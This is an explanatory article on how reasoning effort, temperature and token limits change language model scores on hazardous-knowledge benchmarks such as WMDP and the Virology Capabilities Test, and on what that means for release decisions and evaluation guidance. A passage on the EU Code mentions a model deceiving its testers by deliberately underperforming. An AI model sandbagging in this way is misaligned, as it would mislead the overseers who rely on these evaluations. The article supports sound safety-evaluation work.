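# How extended reasoning and other inference settings change language model scores on hazardous-knowledge benchmarks

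## Hazardous-knowledge benchmarks and the settings a model is run with

A hazardous-knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions that tests whether a language model knows things that could help someone build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Many of these benchmarks test related but less dangerous knowledge as a proxy. AI developers and outside evaluators both run them, developers before they release a model, and the result is usually published as a single percentage. Developers cite these percentages when deciding whether to release a model, whether to let anyone download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and how strict its safeguards should be.

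A model's percentage score depends partly on its inference settings. These are choices about how to run a trained model that don't change its weights. For example, the same model can answer immediately or write several pages of reasoning first, and an evaluator can let it finish reasoning or cut it short. Two evaluators who give the same model the same questions under different settings may report different scores without either making a mistake. A safety decision based on the score therefore also depends on the settings, even when the published account never mentions them.

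### The main benchmarks

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released the best-known public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cyber security and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Each question has four options and one right answer, so random guessing scores about 25%. The number of questions in use has since changed, so a published WMDP score should include its question count. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on its code-writing model CWM, lists 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions.

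The original scoring method used by Li and colleagues leaves no room for reasoning because the model doesn't write anything. A language model computes a numerical score for every possible next piece of text, and they took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest score straight after the question. To test a model in a reasoning mode, an evaluator has to let it write a full response and then extract its answer, which can introduce new errors. Meta found that two of its four models sometimes gave badly formatted multiple-choice answers, and it used a second language model to extract the intended option before scoring.

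Scores on the biology part of WMDP have had little room to rise for some time. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on it in 2024, and the four open-weight models in Meta's report scored between 78.1% and 86.4%. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to its practical ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between models or settings.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is much harder. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that led its development, describes the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience wrote questions based on problems they had met in their own experiments. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed any that a non-expert could answer with a web search. The test kept 322 of more than 500 submissions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

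VCT scores depend on which of several formats is used. The usual format is multiple-response, which *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used to study how much language models help novices. The model sees 4 to 10 statements and gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Guessing true or false at random for each statement gets a four-statement question right once in 16 tries (about 6%) and a ten-statement question right once in 1,024. Guessing therefore scores much lower on VCT than on WMDP, where it gets 25%. The average virologist scores below 25% on VCT.

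SecureBio gave each expert questions from their own declared specialities, and the experts averaged 22.1%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The answer key contains the answers that a few virologists agreed on after review, so the expert baseline measures how often one specialist, working alone with limited time, reaches the same answer as several. SecureBio interprets the low score in much the same way. It also mentions a few questions on which models consistently give answers that differ from the key. If some of those keyed answers are wrong, the practical maximum score is somewhat below 100%.

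SecureBio has built three further sets, which it describes in its assessment of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested in April 2026. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers everyday molecular biology laboratory techniques. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with a short list of pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. Both are modelled on the VCT but contain no images. World Class Biology (WCB) has 96 open questions on rare, advanced knowledge. The model answers in free text and SecureBio grades each answer against a list of things it must and must not contain, so blind guessing scores close to zero.

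Developers also report scores on parts of LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, although it was designed to measure usefulness in ordinary biology research. Safety reports most often use ProtocolQA (finding the step that spoils a laboratory protocol), SeqQA (routine work with DNA and protein sequences), Cloning Scenarios (planning and interpreting a DNA-cloning experiment) and FigQA (reading a scientific figure). All four are multiple-choice tests in which the model selects one answer. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the original's multiple-choice format as a concession that made grading easier, and reports that models have nearly saturated several subsets or passed human performance on them. The new benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks, mostly in more realistic and open-ended forms, and accuracy is 26 to 46 points lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench,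 depending on the model.

| Benchmark | Size and format | Score from blind guessing | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 4,157 questions as first released; single-select, four options | 25% | GPT-4 in 2024: biology 81.6%, chemistry 59.7%, cyber 51.8% |
| VCT | 322 questions, 221 with images; usually multiple-response | About 6% with four statements, near zero with ten | Virologists: 22.1% on average |
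| MBCT | 200 questions, text only; multiple-response | As for VCT | Biologists: median 33% |
| HPCT | Text only; multiple-response | As for VCT | Biologists: median about 31% |
| WCB | 96 questions, text only; free answers graded by rubric | Near zero | Percentile among the experts who took it |
| LAB-Bench subsets | Single-select; 82 questions in ProtocolQA as Meta ran it | One divided by the number of options | Human experts, separately for each subset |

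The expert figures in the last column are not all calculated the same way. The VCT figure is an average over the full set, including images, while those for MBCT and HPCT are medians. Many evaluators run only the 101 text questions of VCT, for which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1%. Meta compares its own text-only results with 22%. A difference of one point matters more for a model that scores 23.8%, as CWM did, than for one that scores 50%.

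### Recall, troubleshooting and stand-ins

These benchmarks mix recall questions with troubleshooting questions. A recall question has an answer that someone could look up, such as, to take a harmless example, which stain makes DNA visible in a gel. A troubleshooting question describes a situation, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. For example, given the steps a student took to run a gel that shows no bands, the test-taker might have to decide which of six explanations could be right. Troubleshooting also draws on facts, but the test-taker has to select the relevant ones and apply them to the case.

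SecureBio built VCT around troubleshooting because much of laboratory competence is tacit knowledge, which researchers learn in lab meetings and from colleagues rather than from textbooks. MBCT and HPCT take the same approach. WMDP's biology questions lean towards recall, but its cyber questions do so less. Of the 2,225 cyber questions in the original set, 1,090 involve reviewing assembly code, reviewing functions or dissecting network packets, so the model has to work through material given in the question. This difference affects how much extra reasoning can be expected to help, and an evaluator who treats WMDP as one kind of test will miss it.

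Most of the sets also omit the most worrying knowledge, because a public file of dangerous questions with correct answers would help an attacker. Li and colleagues collected material that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it, or a component of it. Domain experts flagged anything they thought sensitive, two more experts cross-checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the release against United States export controls. VCT leaves out a small portion of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous. For its private test sets, Meta replaced dangerous organisms with lower-risk ones that have similar properties.

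Li and colleagues ran two models on the public biology questions and on 122 others they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets, and the two scores remained close to each other after the researchers used a training method to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. This is decent evidence that the public biology questions can stand in for the withheld ones. But it comes from two models from 2023, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, and the withheld questions were written through the same process as the public ones. The comparison also doesn't show whether correct answers to either set would get anyone closer to a weapon.

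### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes all the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each token gets a roughly similar amount of computation. A model that has to begin its response with an answer letter such as "B" therefore has to choose the answer in the single step that produces that letter.

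In extended thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each token feeds into the computation of later ones, so the model can use a fact it recalled or an option it eliminated earlier. Developers train models to make good use of this extra text. They often hide the reasoning from the user or show only a summary, so an evaluator may see a one-letter answer that followed several thousand tokens of reasoning.

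Providers offer the mode in four main ways. The simplest is a switch that turns thinking on or off. A second is reasoning effort, a named level such as low, medium or high. Meta ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at "high", and SecureBio ran the GPT-5.5 checkpoint at "xhigh". The levels are not standardized across models, so "high" on one can mean far more reasoning than "high" on another. Some providers instead accept a thinking budget, a number of tokens that guides or limits the length of the reasoning. Others leave the length to the model, which reasons longer on questions that look harder. An evaluator then has to count the tokens to know how much reasoning took place.

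Reasoning is sometimes controlled only by an instruction. CWM's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) includes an instruction to always reason before responding. Meta dropped that prompt for the text-only biology and chemistry questions because CWM appeared to score higher without it. This is weak evidence that reasoning lowers scores, since CWM may well have reasoned without the instruction, but it shows that a developer's default setting doesn't always produce the highest score.

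Two more settings appear in almost every evaluation. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If the model gives token *i* a score z_i, the probability of that token at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At a temperature of 1, the software samples each token from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures increase the probability of the most likely token. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%. At zero, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated attempts at a question give the same or nearly the same answer. At 1 the answers can differ, which is one reason evaluators run a benchmark several times. SecureBio averaged at least ten runs for each of its question sets.

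The token ceiling is the hard limit on the length of a response, which in many interfaces includes the reasoning. A thinking budget may lead a model to wrap up, but a ceiling cuts the text off, and a response cut off before the answer will normally be marked wrong. An evaluator who turns on extended thinking but leaves a low ceiling in place can therefore get a lower score than with thinking off, for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. Meta set the ceiling at 65,536 tokens for all four models, the highest value any of their developers had used, to avoid limiting their reasoning.

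Temperature, by contrast, differed across Meta's comparison because Meta followed each developer's recommendation: 0 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.7 for Qwen3-Coder, and 1.0 for gpt-oss-120b and CWM. SecureBio instead aims to use identical configurations for every model on its public dashboard of biology scores. Both policies are defensible, but they suit different questions, and scores from one are hard to compare with scores from the other. Beam's 61% on HPCT and the 64.7% that SecureBio measured for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint are less than four points apart and come from separate reports, so it would be rash to rank them without matching settings.

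### From a score to a release decision

Several developers have published safety frameworks that describe levels of dangerous capability and commit the developer to certain measures if a model reaches them. Benchmark scores are part of the evidence used to decide which level applies. Meta's report on CWM gives a recent example of this step that is easy to follow. Meta's framework names two catastrophic outcomes in biology and chemistry: the spread of medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. Meta compared CWM with three capable open-weight models that anyone could already download, to assess whether CWM would add anything to what they made possible. It did not try to show directly that CWM falls short of enabling either outcome.

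CWM scored 23.8% on the text-only part of VCT, while the other models scored 25.7% to 40.7%. It scored 31.2% on HPCT, against 33.2% to 48.1% for the others, and 32.7% on MBCT, against 38.5% to 47.4%. It also came last on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. Meta concluded that an open release was unlikely to add to the existing risk, placed the model within its "moderate" threshold, and released the weights.

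An argument like this depends on the settings of all four models. CWM would have looked just as safe if Meta had used settings that lowered its score or set too low a limit on its reasoning. Meta put some effort into elicitation, which means choosing prompts, settings and tools so that a test shows what a model can do. It tried a range of system prompts in each area and reported the best result, and it ran common benchmarks on the three comparison models to check that its set-up had not weakened them. The comparison is still uncertain, because the 95% interval around CWM's score on VCT is about six points either way, enough to overlap with two of the three other models. Users can also choose different settings once the weights are public.

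SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 at the xhigh effort level, using checkpoints without the biological content filter that would otherwise screen requests. A filter that blocks a question lowers the score without changing the model's knowledge. With these settings, a checkpoint scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

### How much the scores show of real risk

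Even a score obtained with good settings may be weak evidence of how much a model could help someone make a weapon. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes this case in most detail. Epoch AI wrote it soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had applied stricter protections to that model because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make such weapons. Epoch AI reviewed the published evaluations of eight developers and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

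Epoch AI finds VCT considerably more informative than the other two public benchmarks, WMDP and ProtocolQA, because VCT aims to test tacit knowledge with practical relevance to work on viruses. It thinks many WMDP questions resemble science-quiz questions. ProtocolQA uses published protocols with planted errors. Epoch AI objects that real errors may look quite different and that a real attacker could download the correct protocol.

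Epoch AI argues that a low score on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is hard to interpret because benchmarks nearly always leave out real-world complications. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary steps. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator gave the model a fair chance to show what it knows, so a low score from a model that ran out of tokens is not good evidence of low risk.

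Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons raise two further objections that, in Epoch AI's view, text-based tests do not fully address. They argue that laboratory work depends partly on manual skill that comes only with practice, and that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Epoch AI sees some merit in both objections but says in partial reply that expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that quite a few people already have access to laboratories.

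Later work has weakened the critique somewhat. When Epoch AI wrote, the best VCT score was 43.8%, and it counted VCT as the one public set of the three that models had not saturated. Scores have since risen, but 52.0% still leaves room for improvement unless the answer key is much worse than anyone has suggested. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a SecureBio researcher, Cai concedes that VCT measures a single exchange, whereas a person seeking help could go on asking for hours. Zhang and colleagues tested this longer use and found that, across their tasks, novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a benchmark score can overstate what an untrained user gets out of a model. None of this work tested people in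 a laboratory, so the objections about hands-on skill and laboratory work remain.

Epoch AI concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to build bioweapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its protections, because the evaluations could not rule out the danger.

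## Deciding what the score should show

Before choosing any settings, an evaluator has to decide what the score should estimate. The score could estimate the model's best possible performance, the performance people get from the product as the developer ships it, or how the model compares with another under similar conditions. Each purpose calls for a different reasoning setting, and a score meant for one can badly mislead a reader who assumes it was meant for another.

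### Three purposes and their settings

To estimate the most a model can do, the evaluator runs it at the highest reasoning effort, with a token ceiling high enough to finish every answer. The configuration with the most reasoning usually scores highest, but Meta's experience with CWM's system prompt suggests this is worth checking. If the developer allows it, the evaluator should also remove any filter that blocks questions, as in SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5.

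To estimate what users get, the evaluator keeps the deployed defaults, meaning the effort level, system prompt and filters that apply when a customer changes nothing. The same model can have different defaults in a chat app and a programming interface, and the developer can update either set without changing the weights, so a default score applies only to a particular product on a particular date.

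Average accuracy is also only part of what users experience. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had run 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs, points out that of two systems with the same accuracy, one may fail on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run. People can work around predictable failures but not random ones. The research was on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), but the same distinction applies to a set of questions.

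To compare two models, the evaluator runs both under matched settings. This is the hardest of the three to specify.

### What "matched" can mean

Matching two models on effort label, number of tokens used, or cost to run gives three different comparisons.

Effort labels are not standardized. On gpt-oss-120b, "high" is the top of three levels, but GPT-5.5 also has "xhigh", so testing GPT-5.5 at "high" does not use its maximum reasoning effort. A new version of a model may also reason for longer than the old one at the same label.

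Token counts aren't fully comparable across models, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways and a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Two models with the same thinking budget may also use different amounts of it, because one may stop early. The evaluator therefore has to compare the tokens each model used rather than the tokens it was allowed.

Cost per question reflects both the number of tokens and the price of each. But prices change, and the price of running an open-weight model depends on who hosts it, so a comparison matched on cost can go out of date even if neither model changes.

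Suppose models A and B both score better when they reason for longer. At the "high" reasoning setting, model A uses 4,000 tokens per question and costs $10 per million tokens, while model B uses 12,000 tokens per question and costs $2.50 per million.

| Matched on | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort label ("high") | 50% (4,000 tokens, 4 cents) | 51% (12,000 tokens, 3 cents) | B ahead by 1 point |
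| Tokens used | 54% (12,000 tokens, 12 cents) | 51% (12,000 tokens, 3 cents) | A ahead by 3 points |
| Cost per question | 50% (4,000 tokens, 4 cents) | 52% (16,000 tokens, 4 cents) | B ahead by 2 points |

Each of the three rows is a fair comparison for some purpose. Matching on cost suits a buyer, or an analyst asking what an attacker with a fixed budget could get. Matching on tokens suits a researcher who wants to know how well each model uses a given length of reasoning. Matching on label is the weakest basis for comparing models from different developers, although it does show what happens when a user switches models and picks the same menu option. In safety work, another option is to run each model at its own best settings. The two models may then differ in label, tokens and cost, but both scores estimate the most each model can do.

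### What the guidance recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described the practices as preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version, so anyone citing AI 800-2 should call it a draft.

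The draft names comparability, external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to real conditions) and cost control as principles for designing a test. The Princeton comment lists a fourth principle, performance optimization, which is the draft's term for elicitation. These principles conflict when an evaluator chooses a reasoning level. The evaluator would use the same setting for every model for comparability, the setting people use for external validity, less reasoning to control cost, and more reasoning to optimize performance. The evaluator has to decide which principles to prioritize based on the purpose of the test.

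Smith (2026), in the trade-press summary *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, says the reason to control cost is that higher reasoning effort can inflate performance. "Inflate" is fair for comparing two models' efficiency, since a developer could raise a model's score by using more computing, but it is the wrong word for a safety test. A correct answer reached after long reasoning still shows that the model can produce it, and anyone who pays for the reasoning can get it.

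One way to control for cost is a fixed allowance. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language account of the draft, gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens, input and output combined, so that no system wins just by using more computing. The weights presumably reflect the higher price that providers usually charge for output. Such an allowance falls somewhere between matching on tokens and matching on cost, because it still ignores price differences between models.

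In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published further guidance that deals with the conflict more directly. Its *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* recommends that scoring always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model, but lets the evaluator's goal determine how strictly to standardize the generation of answers, including prompts and inference settings. The Network reasons that a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. It advises evaluators to choose a reasoning effort that fits their objective and to report it with the results. The glossary adds that elicitation need not aim for the upper limit of a model's capability, only for the level relevant to what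 the evaluator wants to measure.

This advice is sensible, but it leaves the evaluator to choose among labels, tokens and cost. It also does not explain how to interpret the score, a subject that *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists as out of scope.

### The EU Code's elicitation requirements

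The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, goes further for safety tests. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to sign the Code as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and those who sign commit to its terms. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. It must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, meaning getting less out of a model than it can do, and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. The appendix's example methods include adapting test-time compute, the computing a model uses when it runs, which depends partly on how long it reasons.

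At minimum, the developer must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario and the context in which it expects people to use the model, such as the tools connected to it. The appendix doesn't specify an effort level, but a test at the default alone seems unlikely to match those actors' abilities when any paying customer can select a higher level. Appendix 3.4 adds that evaluation teams need enough computing for long and repeated runs.

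A developer can reasonably say it has adapted test-time compute without having used the highest reasoning level. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practice with Appendix 3.2. It counts flexible token limits in cyber tests as adapting test-time compute, along with pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 is the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one of five attempts.

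Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a developer may also treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it already considers safe if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Meta made a similar argument for releasing CWM, although it compared CWM with models already available to the public. The elicitation requirements apply to these benchmarks too. Weak settings on the new model make it look safer than it is, so a dangerous model could be released by mistake. Weak settings on the reference model make the new model look more dangerous by comparison, which may waste the developer's time and money.

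### The case for maximum elicitation

The argument for using maximum settings in a safety test is that a developer who wants to release a model with light safeguards needs evidence that it lacks some dangerous capability. A low score at low effort could mean that the model doesn't have the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but had no room to work out the answer. Only the first explanation supports the release. A low score at the strongest available settings makes the second much less likely. Someone who wants to misuse the model can also change the settings, often by choosing another option from a menu.

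A high score doesn't have this ambiguity, though it can result from luck or from questions leaking into the training data. If a model exceeds a level of concern at its default settings, a more expensive run at maximum effort will rarely change the decision. The case for maximum elicitation is therefore strongest when the default score is below that level, especially just below it. Even then, the best score found is a lower bound, because someone else may find a better prompt.

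Testing at maximum settings is reasonable because a developer can't assume that someone planning an attack will leave the settings alone. The score does misstate ordinary use if most people never change the default. A student who asks a biology question in a free chat app, for example, may get a much weaker answer than the score implies. Critics can therefore fairly object when people describe the score as a measure of ordinary use.

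The cost objection is weaker for question sets than it first appears. A benchmark of 200 questions, run ten times with 20,000 tokens of reasoning per question, would use 40 million tokens and cost $400 at an assumed price of $10 per million. With 2,000 tokens per question, it would cost $40. The $360 difference is small beside the cost of developing a model, though it could matter to a small outside group testing dozens of models on several benchmarks. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. The EU Code offers a workable compromise, letting developers run lighter tests throughout a model's life without meeting Appendix 3 but requiring them to meet it in the full assessment before they put the model on the market.

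Overfitting is a more serious problem. If an evaluator tries many prompts and settings and reports the best result, that score will partly reflect luck as well as any real improvement. If ten prompts are equally good and chance typically moves each score by two points, independently of the others, the best of the ten scores will be about three points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the configuration on a separate set of questions from those used for the final score. Overfitting is much less of a concern for reasoning effort than for prompts, since an evaluator who decides in advance to use the top level hasn't picked the best of several results.

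None of these settings turns a benchmark score into an estimate of what a person could achieve with the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single-shot score, from one question and one response, may be too low for someone who works with several models at length and too high for novices like those in their study, who often did worse than the models alone. They attribute this to the novices not getting the best available contributions from the models.

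That finding is weak support for discounting high scores. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tasks. Most were staff paid hourly with no performance bonus, and the models dated from mid-2025. A determined attacker might be more skilled and try harder. Even these novices outscored the experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. Measuring uplift, which is what a model adds to people's abilities, requires a trial with human participants. The International Network leaves such studies out of its guidance, and NIST is handling them in a separate draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened that draft for comment from 24 November to 22 February.

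### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 48% on a virology benchmark at its default effort and 55% at maximum effort, and the gap is larger than chance would explain. Suppose also that the developer has said a score of 50% or more would be a cause for concern.

An evaluator estimating the most the model can do would report 55% and conclude that the model has reached the level of concern. The developer can then no longer use this benchmark to rule out that the model could help someone build a weapon, although the score doesn't show that it could. The developer would need stronger safeguards or other evidence, such as a trial with people. Reporting only the 48% would be a serious error here, even though the figure is accurate.

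If the purpose is to describe the product, the evaluator would report 48% and conclude that a customer who keeps the default settings gets answers slightly below the 50% level. If customers can select maximum effort themselves, the report should also give the 55%. An average weighted by use would hide the fact that any customer could get the stronger answers. With one request in ten at maximum effort, for example, the average is 48.7%, still under 50%.

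Comparing two models requires scores from the same setting. Suppose the developer's previous model scored 46% at its default and 53% at maximum. The new model is two points ahead at both settings, so the evaluator would report either pair of scores, or both, and conclude that the new model is probably slightly more capable. Comparing the new model's default score of 48% with the old model's maximum of 53% would make the new model look five points weaker. A reader could easily make that mistake with two published reports that each gave a single percentage.

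Which score to compare with the 50% level depends on how the developer chose that level. If it came from the scores of human experts, it isn't tied to any reasoning setting, and the 55% score is the right comparison. If the developer chose it because an earlier model scored 50% at default effort and caused no known harm, the 48% score is the like-for-like comparison. But the earlier model might have scored higher with more reasoning, and it may have caused no known harm partly because few people used it that way. In that case, the developer should retest the earlier model at maximum effort and reconsider the level, rather than keep testing new models at default effort to match the old one.

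## Why longer reasoning raises some knowledge scores and not others

Raising the reasoning effort sometimes barely changes a benchmark score. Evaluators can often predict whether the score will change by looking at why the model gets questions wrong. Longer reasoning may help a lot if the model has the relevant facts but hasn't put them together, whereas a model that never learned the facts will usually still have to guess. Most research on this uses trivia, mathematics and general science, so applying it to hazardous biology requires judging how similar the questions are.

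### How reasoning can raise a score

Some questions require the model to combine several facts that it knows separately. Suppose a student's gel shows no bands, and even the ladder (a ready-made DNA sample that serves as a ruler) is invisible. The ladder never went through the student's DNA extraction, so a bad extraction can't explain why it is missing, and the fault probably lies in the stain or the gel. Extended thinking lets the model make these connections one at a time instead of all at once.

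Written reasoning also helps with calculations. Making 50 ml of a 0.2 millimolar solution from a 10 millimolar stock takes 1 ml of stock, and a model can write out the division and then check the units. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) measured the effect on competition mathematics by forcing models to leave their reasoning empty. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b solved 25.9% of the problems without reasoning and 80.9% with it. The gap would presumably be smaller on a dilution question, because laboratory arithmetic is easier.

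In single-select tests, a model can also use reasoning to eliminate wrong options. Ruling out one of four raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%, and ruling out two raises it to 50%. Elimination helps less in VCT's multiple-response format, where several statements may be true, but small improvements in accuracy on each statement compound. If errors are independent, a model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time gets all six right about 53% of the time, rising to about 74% at 95% accuracy per statement.

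### Recalling a fact the model already holds

Reasoning can help even when a question only requires recalling a single fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Users can switch reasoning on or off in all three, so the researchers could compare the two modes with the same weights. They took 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets, sampled up to 100 answers per question, and computed pass@k (at least one correct answer in k attempts). Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets and nearly doubled it in some cases. Single-fact questions gained about as much as complex ones, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

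Part of the gain came from extra computation, regardless of the reasoning's content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the filler on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. One copy of the phrase helped less than many copies, so turning reasoning on doesn't explain the result by itself. On the first set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

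The rest of the gain came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers extracted these facts from the reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain, while filler of similar length did considerably worse.

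In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models hold facts they can't recall. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing piece without thinking. They then asked the model four ordinary questions about the fact and counted the fact as known only if most of the model's answers to each question were right.

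The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that weren't stored. The strict definition of knowing a fact may exaggerate these gains, since a small improvement on one of the four questions can change a fact's classification from unknown to known. But the difference between stored and unstored facts is large and fits the idea that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

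Thinking helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones. Specialist virology facts are presumably closer to the rare kind. Thinking would help less if a model's developer had kept virology papers out of the training data, because the model would have learned fewer of those facts.

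The answer format probably affects this kind of gain too. Models in the same study were worse at naming the answer when a question reversed the order in which the source text gave the facts. This difficulty disappeared in multiple-choice form, where a model only had to recognise the answer. Better recall should therefore raise scores less on WMDP, which lists the right answer among four options, than on WCB's free-answer questions. This is an inference from general knowledge questions, since Calderon and colleagues did not test hazardous material.

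A small amount of reasoning may be enough for recall. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, allowing gpt-oss-20b to reason raised its score on the trivia set TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%, with traces that averaged 94 tokens. Adding an instruction to think step by step raised the score by another 1.1 points. The same instruction raised GPT-5.2's score from 90.8% to 91.5%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained about one point when allowed to reason, perhaps because it had stored too few facts.

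### How reasoning can lower a score

A model may reach a correct answer and then abandon it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports this from experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers let models submit answers to the same task repeatedly and normally scored the best submission. Scoring the first or last submission instead lowered results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models later replaced correct answers with worse ones. After each submission, the prompt invited the model to refine its answer or try something quite different, which may have encouraged more switching than ordinary reasoning would.

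A model can also generate false facts that support a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in each reasoning trace. On one question set, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were correct, but 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. The gap shrank but remained, which suggests that a false intermediate fact itself makes a wrong answer more likely.

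### Fourteen models on factual questions

The most direct evidence against expecting much from longer reasoning comes from Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, first released in September 2025 and later revised. They ran 14 models without search or other tools on three sets:

- SimpleQA, from which they sampled 800 short factual questions, such as who received a particular award in a given year.
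- FACTS Parametric, from which they sampled 600 questions that reflect what people commonly want to know.
- FRAMES, whose 824 questions often require several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

They varied the amount of reasoning in whichever way each model allowed. For GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b, they used low, medium and high reasoning effort, and for Grok-3 mini they used low and high. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro thinking budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 budgets of 1,024 to 4,096. For five smaller open-weight models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, up to 12 times.

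The researchers told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions under that instruction, so the researchers removed it for those two. A language model marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In a check of 300 responses, its marks differed from human marks on two.

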